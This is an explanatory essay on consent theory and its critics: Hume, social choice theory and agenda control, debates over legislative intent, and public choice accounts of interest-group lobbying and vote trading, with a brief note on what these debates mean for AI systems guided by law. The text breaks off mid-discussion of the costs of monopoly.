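# Does law encode power rather than consent? Public choice, regulatory capture and critical legal objections, and what they mean for AI that follows the law

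## What does it mean to say that law rests on consent, and who denies it?

The consent of the governed is the idea that laws bind people because those people have agreed to them, either directly or through representatives and fair procedures. It is the standard justification for law in democracies, and the American Declaration of Independence of 1776 rests the "just powers" of government on it. Critics have long argued that the idea is mostly false, and that the rules in force at any time reflect what powerful people, then or earlier, were able to get. These critics include free-market economists, judges, left-wing law professors, feminists and lawyers from former colonies, who disagree about much else, including how power gets into the rules.

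The word *legitimacy* causes confusion in this debate because philosophers use it for the right to rule, while sociologists who follow Max Weber use it for people's belief that their rulers have that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two uses. Propaganda may convince people that a dictator has the right to rule when he doesn't, so *perceived legitimacy* is a better name for the belief.

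### Statutes, regulations and court decisions

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. Case law is the body of rules that courts build as they decide disputes and follow earlier decisions.

American air pollution law contains all of these. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health" and left the numbers to the agency, which set them by regulation. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not weigh the cost to industry when setting them, a point the statute did not expressly address. A factory owner who wants to know the law has to read the statute, the regulation and the ruling.

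Defenders of the consent view find consent in both statutes and regulations, though less directly in regulations. Voters elect the legislators who pass statutes and can vote them out. For regulations, voters elect the legislators who delegate power to the agency and the president who appoints its head. American agencies must also usually publish a draft rule and accept comments from anyone.

Case law is the furthest removed from voters' consent. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, and voters don't elect them. The usual defence is that judges apply statutes and a constitution that the people's representatives adopted, and that the legislature can correct a court's reading of a statute by passing a clearer one, though correcting a constitutional ruling takes an amendment. The judges' distance from voters does little harm if they mostly apply what others enacted, but it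 matters a lot if they mostly make their own choices.

### From Locke's compact to fair procedure

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), started from the premise that people are by nature free and equal, and that nobody may subject them to political power without their own consent. Everyone who joins a political community agrees to join, and after that the majority decides for all. Locke defended majority rule on practical grounds. A community has to act as one body, but unanimity is next to impossible because some people are ill, some are busy, and the rest have different opinions and opposed interests. A society that needed everyone's agreement for every law would fall apart at once. Someone who votes against a tax has therefore still consented to it indirectly, by agreeing to majority rule.

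Locke denied that a father's promise could bind his son, so each later generation has to consent for itself, yet few people ever expressly promise to obey. Locke's answer was *tacit consent*. Anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land, taking a lodging for a week or travelling on the highway, agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. But Locke also held that tacit consent never makes anyone a member of the society, so a lifelong resident who has promised nothing has roughly the same standing as a law-abiding foreign visitor.

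A century later Immanuel Kant dropped the claim that anyone had actually agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he turned the social contract into a test of whether everybody *could* have consented to a given law. In the twentieth century, John Rawls applied a similar test to the essentials of a constitution, which all citizens, as reasonable people, should be able to endorse. Hypothetical consent of this kind needs no historical record or promises, but it may no longer be consent. A customer who never took out a loan owes the bank nothing, even if a sensible customer would have taken it. The philosopher John Simmons objects that hypothetical consent confuses showing that a state is a good thing to have with showing that a particular state has a right to rule a particular person.

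Modern procedural accounts focus on how people make laws. For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that is itself lawful and based on open argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes how opinion forms in an unregulated public sphere of conversation, press and associations, then reaches parliament, which turns it into law. When this goes well, citizens can see themselves as having made the rules they have to obey.

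Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, expects less agreement. He argues that because people disagree about justice itself, a law's authority cannot come from everyone finding it just. He thinks majority voting still respects people because it involves "a commitment to give equal weight to each person's view" (quoted in Eisgruber 2012, *Democracy and Disagreement*). David Estlund reads Waldron as keeping one strong condition from the older tradition, that political authority must in principle be justifiable to each person it binds, including many who are mistaken.

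Estlund also asks why, if fairness is all that matters, people should vote rather than flip a coin, which is also fair. One reply, from Thomas Christiano, is that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals.

Philosophers class several of these procedural views as successors to consent theory rather than versions of it. People rarely make that distinction in ordinary political argument, where "you consented" usually means something like "you had a fair say and lost". This version is the most worth attacking because it assumes much less about history than Locke's theory did.

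### Hume's objection

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume replied to Locke's followers that almost no government had ever asked for its subjects' consent, and that nearly all began in conquest or usurpation. Their preferred example was the English Revolution of 1688–89, in which Parliament replaced one king with another. Hume pointed out that a majority of seven hundred people made that decision for nearly ten million. Most of the ten million were probably content with the result, but nobody gave them the choice, and the new government punished those who refused to submit. Hume reckoned that even in democratic Athens, fewer than a tenth of the people bound by a law had voted on it, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

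Locke anticipated some of this. The *Second Treatise* argues that governments are older than written records, so the absence of recorded compacts proves little. Locke also remarked in passing that past practice is weak evidence of what is rightful. That seems correct, and it weakens the historical half of Hume's case, because a government that began in conquest could in principle win its subjects' agreement afterwards.

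Hume's strongest argument is against the claim that people tacitly consent to a government by staying under it. He argued that staying can count as consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people who believe they owe obedience by birth don't think that. Most of them also can't leave. A poor peasant knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared calling his staying consent to saying that a man freely accepts a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

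Hume added a less famous argument that may be better. Suppose a usurper drives out the lawful king and rules quietly for a dozen years over people who detest him. Then the king returns and the people welcome him. If living quietly under a ruler counts as consent, the people consented to the usurper as much as they now consent to the king, so this kind of consent cannot distinguish a rightful government from a wrongful one.

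Hume's objections don't apply to Kant's hypothetical test, and Kant conceded the point about violent beginnings. They apply only partly to procedural theories, since a modern voter gets a say that Hume's peasant never had. Procedural theories avoid the objections fully only if that say is real, and Hume had a low opinion of elections, which he described as either a few great men combining to decide for everyone or a crowd following a ringleader. Whether modern elections and legislatures do better is a factual question, and most of the later critics base their case on it.

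Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, and denied only that it was common. He thought people should obey government because society could not survive without obedience. He also thought this made the appeal to promises redundant, since people must keep promises for the same reason, that society needs them to, and that reason justifies obedience directly. So a proof that nobody agreed to a law would not settle whether to obey it, because a rule that a conqueror imposed can still be useful. Several of the modern arguments don't explain why a lack of consent would remove this reason to obey.

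### Origin, content and function

"Law encodes power" can mean at least three things, and critics often run them together:

- **Origin:** the powerful get laws made, and other people have little say.
- **Content:** the rules favour the powerful, whoever made them.
- **Function:** people's belief in the law protects those on top, because it makes their position look natural or deserved.

Powerful groups can make a law that neither favours them nor lends them respectability. Suppose steel companies write a bill for a tariff on imported steel, pay for the campaigns of the legislators who pass it, and get their tariff. Foreign governments then retaliate against steel exports, which leaves the companies slightly worse off than before, and every newspaper calls the tariff a racket.

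Suppose instead that the companies play no part, and voters approve the tariff in a fair referendum because they want to keep the steel towns alive. The voters know that most of the money will go to shareholders, and this doesn't improve their opinion of the shareholders. In this case, the content claim is true and the other two are false.

A law could favour the rich through its function alone. Suppose a legislature under no pressure from anyone sets one low, uniform tariff on all imports and spends the revenue on things everybody uses. Neither the way the rule was made nor its terms favour the rich. But a mill worker may look at this even-handed rule, conclude that the whole economy runs on such rules, and stop asking how the owner got the mill.

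The claims also weaken the consent view in different ways. The origin claim, if true, directly undermines procedural theories, because they depend on everyone having a fair say. The content claim doesn't refute those theories, since a fair vote still has losers. It is a stronger objection under Kant's test, because people who would always bear a rule's burdens and never benefit could hardly have agreed to it.

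The function claim weakens the appeal that defenders of existing law make to the fact that most people accept it. Acceptance is poor evidence of consent if the law itself produced the acceptance. Hume noticed something similar when he wrote that people "willingly consent" to an established prince because long possession has already persuaded them that he has a title.

Each claim needs its own kind of proof. A claim about a law's origin requires evidence of who pushed for it and what would have passed without them, while a claim about its content requires evidence of who gains and who loses. A claim about function is the hardest to prove, because one has to find out what people believe, then show that the law helped make them believe it and that the belief keeps somebody in power. An industry can benefit from a rule without having bought it, as the referendum tariff shows, so inferring origin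 from content is a mistake, and probably the most tempting one.

### The schools

The table lists the main schools of criticism, along with social choice theory, which supplies some of their tools. The dates are approximate. The last column gives each school's main emphasis, though individual members depart from it.

| School | Dates | Founding figures | Main idea | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
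| Social choice theory | From 1951 | Kenneth Arrow | Votes may not add up to a coherent group will, so whoever sets the agenda can steer the result | Origin |
| Public choice theory | 1950s–60s | James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock | Voters, legislators and officials pursue their own interests, and organised groups profit | Origin, content |
| Legal realism | 1920s–30s | Karl Llewellyn, Jerome Frank | Rules often leave disputed cases open, and judges' views of policy and fairness fill the gap | Origin |
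| Law and society research | 1960s–70s | Marc Galanter | Parties that litigate often can shape the rules in their own favour | Origin, content |
| Critical legal studies (CLS) | From 1977 | Duncan Kennedy, Roberto Unger | Law is politics, and it makes hierarchy look natural, necessary or fair | Content, function |
| Critical race theory (CRT) | 1970s–80s | Derrick Bell, Kimberlé Crenshaw | Law maintains racial hierarchy, even where it never mentions race | Origin, content, function |
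| Feminist legal theory | 1970s–80s | Catharine MacKinnon, Robin West | Legal standards take men's lives as the norm | Content, function |
| Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) | 1990s | Makau Mutua, B. S. Chimni, Antony Anghie | International law has colonial origins and still works unequally | Origin, content, function |

Some of the thinkers in the table accept consent as an ideal. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding book of public choice, Buchanan and Tullock wanted constitutional rules that everyone could accept, which puts them closer to Locke than to most others in the table. They objected that everyday politics falls short of that standard. Others distrust the standard itself. The political theorist Carole Pateman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, warned that talk of consent can hide relations of subordination, which is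 a function claim about consent theory.

The dispute now has practical consequences because some researchers want AI systems to treat law as a guide to what people value. John Nay, who works on legal informatics, argued in 2023 that law is the most legitimate source of societal values available, while conceding that it partly reflects historical political power. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues survey the field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) and attribute the advantages of this approach mainly to law's public legitimacy. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, but they have almost no say in the documents that AI companies write to govern their models. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues leave open what an AI system should do with laws that reflect or amplify disparities of power, and they warn that AI could magnify biases already in the law.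 How serious these problems are depends on which of the critics' three claims are right, and how often.

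## Can a legislature have a coherent will?

A majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that each option loses to another. This possibility undermines both the reply "you had a fair say and lost" and Locke's argument for majority rule, which rest on the assumption that a vote shows what most people want. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, grew out of this problem.

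Suppose a three-member legislature has a budget surplus that will pay for a bridge, a school or a tax cut, but only one of them.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | Bridge | School | Tax cut |
| Boyd | School | Tax cut | Bridge |
| Cole | Tax cut | Bridge | School |

Ames and Cole prefer the bridge to the school, Ames and Boyd prefer the school to the tax cut, and Boyd and Cole prefer the tax cut to the bridge. Each member ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. None of the three options is what we now call a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote.

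Legislatures usually vote on two options at a time, and the winner faces the next option. If the chair starts with the bridge against the school, the bridge wins and then loses to the tax cut. If the chair starts with the school against the tax cut, the bridge wins in the end. If the chair starts with the bridge against the tax cut, the school does. In each case, the option that enters last wins, so the chair can choose the law by choosing the order, without changing anyone's mind. This power to decide which options members vote on, and in what order, is called *agenda control*.

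So far the members have voted sincerely, backing whichever of two options they prefer without looking ahead. The first order then ends in the tax cut, which Ames likes least. If Ames looks ahead and votes for the school in the opening round, the school survives and then beats the tax cut. But even if all three members look ahead, each order still produces a different winner, so the chair can still choose the outcome by working out which order leads to it.

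### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some cleverer procedure could avoid the problem, and in 1951 proved that none can if it has to meet five conditions. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, a procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking must:

- work for any rankings that people might have;
- always produce a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle;
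- put one option above another whenever everybody does;
- have no dictator, that is, nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows;
- decide between any two options by looking only at how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails the second.

A points system, which most people suggest when they meet the problem, always gives a ranking but breaks the last condition. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Three members of a committee of five rank the bridge first, the school second and the tax cut last, while the other two rank the school first, the tax cut second and the bridge last. The school wins by seven points to six, although most members prefer the bridge. If the two school supporters now swap their second and third choices, the bridge wins by eight to seven.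 The winner changes because two members now rank the tax cut below the bridge, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the bridge is better than the school.

Some of Arrow's conditions are open to dispute. He considered only procedures that use rankings, because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense. Procedures in which voters grade the options can escape the theorem. The first condition is also stricter than some real cases require. Majority voting never cycles if everybody places the options on the same scale, say from cheap to expensive, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite.

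In *Lost in Translation*, the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins argue that Arrow did not prove that democratic decisions are generally incoherent, though people often think he did. For each procedure, he needed only one set of rankings that causes a problem, even one that no real group would ever hold, and his proof doesn't show how often problems occur. Three people can strictly rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. The chance of a cycle would be one in eighteen if all the combinations were equally likely, but they aren't.

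### Moving a majority anywhere

Cycles become a bigger problem when a policy has more than one dimension. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied voters who choose between points in a space and prefer the one closer to their ideal. Suppose Ames, Boyd and Cole have to set spending on roads and schools, in millions of dollars. Ames wants 20 for roads and 20 for schools, Boyd wants 30 and 20, and Cole wants 20 and 30. The table shows four votes, each between the current budget and a new proposal, and gives every budget's distance from each member's ideal.

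| Budget (roads, schools) | Ames | Boyd | Cole | Who votes for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23, 23 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (starting point) |
| 26, 26 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Boyd, Cole |
| 26, 15 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Ames, Boyd |
| 34, 24 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | Boyd, Cole |
| 7, 24 | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | Ames, Cole |

The members end up spending 7 million on roads, though none of them wanted less than 20 million. A majority supported every step, yet all three members like the final budget less than the one they started with. McKelvey proved that someone who controls the agenda can lead sincere voters from any starting point to any other, unless the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to a much wider class of preferences.

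The setter in this example also needs the power to stop further proposals, because if any member could now propose the original budget again, it would pass unanimously. More generally, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the voters' ideals than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end near the middle. That makes McKelvey's theorem less alarming as a description of ordinary politics, though an agenda setter who can close the debate at a convenient moment escapes part of this restraint.

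Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, tried agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on which aircraft to buy. They designed the meeting's agenda to bring about the result they wanted, and it did. *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes the episode. Because one vote could have been luck, they also ran committees in the laboratory, where they could set the members' preferences and change only the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision within some range of circumstances, though they didn't yet know how wide the range was.

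An agenda of questions can do this even when there is no cycle. Suppose two members of a club want only small planes, two want only large ones, and one wants a mixture, which is everyone else's second choice. The mixed fleet would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But if the first question on the agenda is "One type of plane or two?" and members answer according to their favourite fleet, the club rejects the mixture by four votes to one without ever voting on it against either alternative.

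These members could save the mixture by thinking ahead, and according to much of the theoretical literature, such strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* questions this conclusion because it assumes a simple kind of agenda, in which amendments are voted on in pairs, while committees and Congress often use other kinds. With those other kinds, agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters.

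### From cycles to the will of the people

The political scientist William Riker drew the most sweeping conclusion from this work. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he rejected what he called "populism", the view that votes reveal the will of the people and that governments ought to carry it out. He argued that the same preferences can produce different winners under different fair procedures, and that agenda setters and strategic voters can exploit this. An observer who sees only the result therefore can't tell whether it reflects what people wanted or how somebody arranged the vote. Riker gave elections the smaller role of letting voters remove officials.

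Lawyers used this argument against legislative intent, the purpose that judges look for when a statute is unclear. In "Statutes' Domains" (1983), Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that a legislature has many members and therefore no hidden design for a court to discover, only outcomes that depend on the order of votes and on bargains between members. In his view, a judge who tries to work out how the legislature would have settled a question it never faced is guessing, so courts should not apply a statute to cases it doesn't clearly cover. According to *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, Easterbrook's article is widely seen as a foundation of textualism, the view that judges should apply a statute's words and not search for the intentions behind them. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar argument in a 1992 article, "Congress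 Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", which called legislative intent a self-contradictory expression.

Voting cycles are weaker evidence against legislative intent than they seem. In a cycle, a majority would have preferred some alternative to the bill that passed, but legislators can still agree on what that bill was for. If the bridge bill passes, Ames, Boyd and Cole all know that it is meant to get traffic over the river, even though two of them would have preferred the tax cut.

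Easterbrook's narrower point still holds. Suppose the ground turns out to be too soft for a bridge, and a court has to decide whether the money may pay for a ferry. If the judge asks what the legislature would have done had it thought of ferries, the answer may depend on when someone would have proposed the ferry and which alternatives it would have faced in a vote.

### When members are consistent and majorities aren't

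Majorities can contradict themselves about facts and reasons as well as preferences, which is a deeper problem for legislative intent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose the three legislators are considering an old dam.

| Legislator | Is the dam unsafe? | Should the state rebuild it if it is unsafe? | Should the state rebuild it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
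| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Boyd thinks the dam is unsafe but wants the owner to pay. Cole would pay to replace an unsafe dam but thinks this one is safe. Each member's view is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for rebuilding while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This allows another form of agenda control, since a chair who wants a new dam can put the two reasons to the vote and treat the conclusion as settled.

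In 2002 List and Pettit proved a theorem that resembles Arrow's. They showed that a procedure can't always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, looking only at what members think about that question.

On the simplest account of intent, which Tan (2024) defends in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, a legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend. If a bare majority is enough, the legislature in the dam case holds views that can't all be true. Collins and Tan offer an alternative on which the legislature is an agent with its own point of view. Its procedures and structures shape that point of view, and no tally of members' intentions determines it. List and Pettit likewise think that a group can be consistent if it lets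 its past decisions restrict its later ones, even when a majority of members would now go the other way. The group may then hold a view that most of its members reject.

### Why Congress doesn't go round in circles

Real legislatures pass budgets and then leave them alone for a year. Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed this to legislative rules. Committees have separate subjects, and amendments must be relevant to the bill under debate, so most proposals that could upset a decision never reach a vote.

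In the budget example, suppose the rules require separate votes on roads and schools. Two of the three members want 20 for roads and two want 20 for schools, so both amounts win, and no change to just one of them could get a majority. The cycling stops at Ames's ideal. Boyd and Cole would both prefer 24 for each, but the rules don't let them propose changing both amounts together. The rules therefore make the outcome predictable, even though a majority would prefer a different one. This explains how Shepsle could believe in stable legislatures and still reject legislative intent.

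Riker answered that legislatures choose their rules too, and that members who keep losing will try to change them, so the instability moves to the choice of rules. Lupia and McCubbins reply that some obstacles to change aren't anybody's choice. The voters in McKelvey's model can hold another vote without effort and know exactly what each option will bring. Real legislators have limited time and energy and don't know what a new policy will do, so they leave alone many decisions they could in theory overturn. This seems right, but these limits protect whatever is already law, however it became law.

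The political theorist Gerry Mackie challenged Riker's evidence instead. His *Democracy Defended* reexamines the episodes from American history in which Riker thought he had found cycles or manipulation. The first concerned a 1956 House bill to fund school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then voted down the amended bill.

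On Riker's account, a majority wanted the original bill, but the amendment split that majority because Southern Democrats wouldn't vote for aid that came with desegregation. Opponents of any aid had helped to pass the amendment. If they sincerely preferred a desegregated programme to a segregated one, though they wanted neither, the House's majority preferences formed a true cycle. If they voted for the amendment only to kill the bill, they had manipulated the result. Riker's later version no longer included a cycle but still described manipulation.

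Mackie (2003) points out in *Assuming irrational actors* that this left a puzzle, because members who wanted both aid and desegregation could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. Riker argued that their constituents wouldn't have stood for it. But when the same issue came up again in 1957, the same legislators did vote against the amendment. Mackie's objection is convincing, because the supposed constraint had disappeared within a year. Mackie treats Riker's other cases in the same way, including the 1840s votes on whether to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico. *More of Riker's cycles debunked* begins to address the remaining claims of cycling in the political science literature.

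Cycles seem to be uncommon elsewhere, but they do occur. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies of 265 elections and found 25 cycles. The general rate is probably lower, since researchers have more reason to write about an election that has a cycle.

Congress may be a bad place to look for cycles. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book, grants for the sake of argument that Congress has never had a single cycle, but thinks this would show little, because two-party discipline and yes-or-no votes keep most alternatives off the floor. He expects cycles to be common where more options are open, as in a presidential primary with many candidates or a class choosing the format of its exam. The voting record can also hide a cycle. If the bridge beats the school and then loses to the tax cut, nobody votes between the school and the tax cut, which is the vote that would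 reveal the cycle. Mackie has shown that Riker's proof of widespread chaos fails, but an absence of visible cycles doesn't show that the agenda made no difference.

### Intent as a plan

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins gives the fullest defence of legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). Ekins agrees that the private hopes of hundreds of members can't be added up into one intention, but denies that legislative intent has to be such a sum. When a group acts together, its intention is the plan its members act on. Legislators share a standing plan to make law by majority vote, and each bill puts a particular plan before them, which they can all read and debate. Members who vote no still accept that this plan will be the legislature's act if the bill passes. A member who votes yes to please a donor has adopted the same plan as one who believes in it, just as a bricklayer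 working only for the wages still helps to build the house the architect drew.

This deals well with cycles and mixed motives. It helps less when the plan doesn't cover the question in dispute, or when few members know what is in the plan.

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman put 171 questions to 137 congressional staff in 2011 and 2012. Staff draft bills for members of Congress, and those surveyed were mostly lawyers, from both parties and both chambers. Republicans and Democrats alike ranked legislative history, which includes the reports committees write to explain a bill, as the most important guide to a statute after its text. The staff also said they ignored some of the rules judges use to read statutes. For example, judges presume that no phrase is redundant, but drafters repeat themselves on purpose to satisfy groups with a stake in the bill.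 Judges may also presume that a word means the same thing throughout a statute, even when different committees wrote different parts of it.

So somebody in Congress usually had a purpose in mind and wrote it down, but that purpose may not belong to Congress as a whole. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, doesn't think the survey refutes the sceptics' claim that Congress as a body has no intention about the hard questions that typically reach the courts. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that intent is a fiction, but attributes this to how Congress is organised rather than to voting paradoxes. A company can have intentions because its structure delegates decisions to particular people, and Congress has no such structure. On this view, a committee report is good evidence of what the committee meant but much weaker evidence of what the members who voted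 for the bill meant.

### The damage to consent

The theorems are most damaging to the idea that a statute expresses *the* will of the people, meaning the one result their preferences called for. Sometimes no such result exists, and even when one does, the agenda can keep it from winning. Locke's picture of a body that moves where the majority wants works only if the majority wants one thing.

Waldron's defence of voting doesn't require a legislature to have a coherent will, since majority rule gives each person's view equal weight even when majority preferences form a cycle. Levmore adds that majority rule won't select an option that loses to every other one, as a dictator easily might. This advantage is real when a legislature is choosing among four bills, but smaller in McKelvey's setting, where almost every budget can beat some other budget. Kant's test is also unaffected, because it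 depends on what people could agree to, which no vote settles.

But consent by fair procedure requires people to have some equal share in deciding what comes to a vote, as well as an equal vote. Boyd and Cole each had one of the three votes on both the roads and the schools, and they still lost because of a rule about which proposals they could make. The theorems prove that whoever decides what comes to a vote, whether a committee chair or an industry with influence over the chair, can sometimes get a law passed when a majority would have preferred another. They can't show how often anyone uses that power, or for whose benefit.

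## Why would small organised groups get the laws they want?

Suppose a law limits sugar imports. Higher prices cost each of 300 million people $10 a year, and each of 3,000 growers earns an extra $1 million a year. The losses and gains both total $3 billion, so the country as a whole gains nothing, and the losers outnumber the winners by 100,000 to one. A *public-interest theory* of regulation, in which governments make rules to correct market failures such as pollution or monopoly, gives no reason to expect this law.

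Sugar quotas make sense if people in politics pursue their own interests, as public choice theory assumes. A shopper who spent an evening learning about the quotas would lose more than $10 worth of time for a tiny chance of changing anything. A grower has a million dollars at stake and can afford to hire a lobbyist.

### Who pays for the lobbying

Economists often summarise this as "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs", but the underlying argument is stricter. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group won't voluntarily work for a shared aim, even if all of them would gain from it. His argument also applies to a group of three thousand growers.

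Suppose a campaign for the import limit costs $30 million and is sure to succeed. If every grower pays $10,000, each ends up $990,000 better off. But a grower who pays nothing gets the same import limit, and the missing $10,000 hardly affects the campaign. Every grower can reason this way, so the campaign never raises the money. Shoppers who want to stop the law have the same problem, and each has far less to gain.

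If one company grows 2 per cent of the sugar, its share of the $3 billion is $60 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign and still come out $30 million ahead. In general, a member will pay alone if its own gain is larger than the campaign's cost, which here means having more than 1 per cent of the group's gain. Olson called a group with such a member *privileged*. Its smaller members get the benefit free, which he described as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. The big company will stop spending once another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return, so even a privileged group usually lobbies less than would be best for its members as a whole.

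If no member would pay alone but the group is small enough for members to notice who hasn't paid, it may or may not organise. A larger group needs compulsion, as with taxes, or a *selective incentive*, a benefit that only contributors receive. Trade associations, for example, offer members market statistics, credit checks on customers and help with collecting bills. Most of them are also small. Olson cites a count of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members.

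His best illustration may be the American Farm Bureau, which began as a network of local associations that gave farmers access to government advisers, with members getting help first. The Bureau had 466,000 members in 1921, but an agreement then restricted the advisers' work for it, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000. Over the same years, the Bureau was winning more laws that farmers liked. If farmers had joined to support the lobbying, membership should have risen.

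In Olson's theory, an industry with a few big firms can win a tariff or a tax loophole, but business as a whole is a large group with the usual difficulty in raising money. The theory therefore does not predict that business as a whole will rule, and Olson noted that business had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. People with no organisation at all do worst, and Olson listed consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers among them.

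According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is wrong, because people in laboratory games who could keep all their money typically put about half of it into a common fund at first, and less in later rounds. But Olson's argument about the sugar law requires only that the growers raise more than the shoppers, and they probably still would.

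### Trading votes

Organised groups still need a majority in the legislature, and members can build one by trading votes. Suppose three members, Ames, Boyd and Cole, each want a project for their own district. Each project costs $12 million, split equally among the three districts, and is worth $10 million to the district that gets it and nothing to the others. On its own, each project would lose by two votes to one. But if Ames and Boyd agree to vote for each other's projects, both pass. Their districts each pay $8 million and get a project worth $10 million, while Cole's district pays $8 million and gets nothing. Together, the two projects cost $4 million more than they are worth, even though each won a majority and nobody broke a rule.

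Vote trading isn't always harmful. If each project were worth $15 million to its district, it would still lose on a separate vote, but a trade would let this worthwhile project pass. A trade also isn't certain to happen, because every member wants to give as little as possible in return. Olson compared the members to a few large firms that would all gain from a price agreement but can't settle how to divide the market.

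In *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule people would accept if they knew such deals were possible. They started from unanimity. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan saw unanimity as the political counterpart of a market exchange, which happens only if both sides agree. Under any weaker rule, some people can impose costs on others who did not consent, as Ames and Boyd did to Cole.

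Unanimity is hard to reach, though, because everyone has to be persuaded and anyone can hold out for a bribe. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always favour unanimity if reaching decisions cost nothing. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that if only those costs mattered, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. People therefore have to balance the two costs. The table gives invented figures for a town of 100 voters.

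| Votes needed | Expected harm from other people's decisions | Cost of reaching a decision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| 51 | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| 75 | $15 | $30 | $45 |
| 100 | $0 | $90 | $90 |

These townspeople would require 75 votes. With other figures they might choose 51 or 90, and they could sensibly use different rules for different subjects. According to Econlib's review of the book, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want a rule closer to unanimity for decisions that threatened their property, and a smaller majority for schools or police.

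This makes public choice partly a theory of consent. Buchanan and Tullock, unlike Locke, treated majority rule as one option among many that people might or might not agree to in advance. A law can then rest on the consent of someone who voted against it, but only if that person would have accepted the voting rule.

But a demanding voting rule also protects whatever is already law. The sugar growers could never have got their import limit under unanimity, but once it exists they can veto its repeal unless the shoppers buy them out. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that people who mind being stuck with a bad law as much as having one imposed on them would choose a simple majority. It seems more natural to assume that people who don't already own a great deal mind both equally.

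### The cost of winning a privilege

The sugar law, as described so far, only moves money from shoppers to growers. Economists used to treat most of what a monopoly takes from its customers as a transfer too, and their estimates of the harm were tiny. Arnold Harberger put it at 0.07 per cent of American national product for 1929. Tullock thought these estimates left out a large part of the cost.

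In this example, it costs a ferry $10 to carry each passenger. In the table, *riders' surplus* is what the trips are worth to riders minus what they pay.

| Price | Tickets a day | Company's profit | Riders' surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 1,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $11 | 900 | $900 | $4,050 |
| $12 | 800 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| $13 | 700 | $2,100 | $2,450 |
| $14 | 600 | $2,400 | $1,800 |
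| $15 | 500 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

Competition between ferries would push the price down to $10. If the city lets only one company operate, that company will charge $15, the price that maximises its profit. Riders then lose $3,750 a day. The company gets $2,500 of this, shown as a rectangle on the usual diagram of price against quantity. Nobody gets the other $1,250, shown as a triangle, because it is the value of trips that people no longer take. Economists counted only the triangle as a loss to society.

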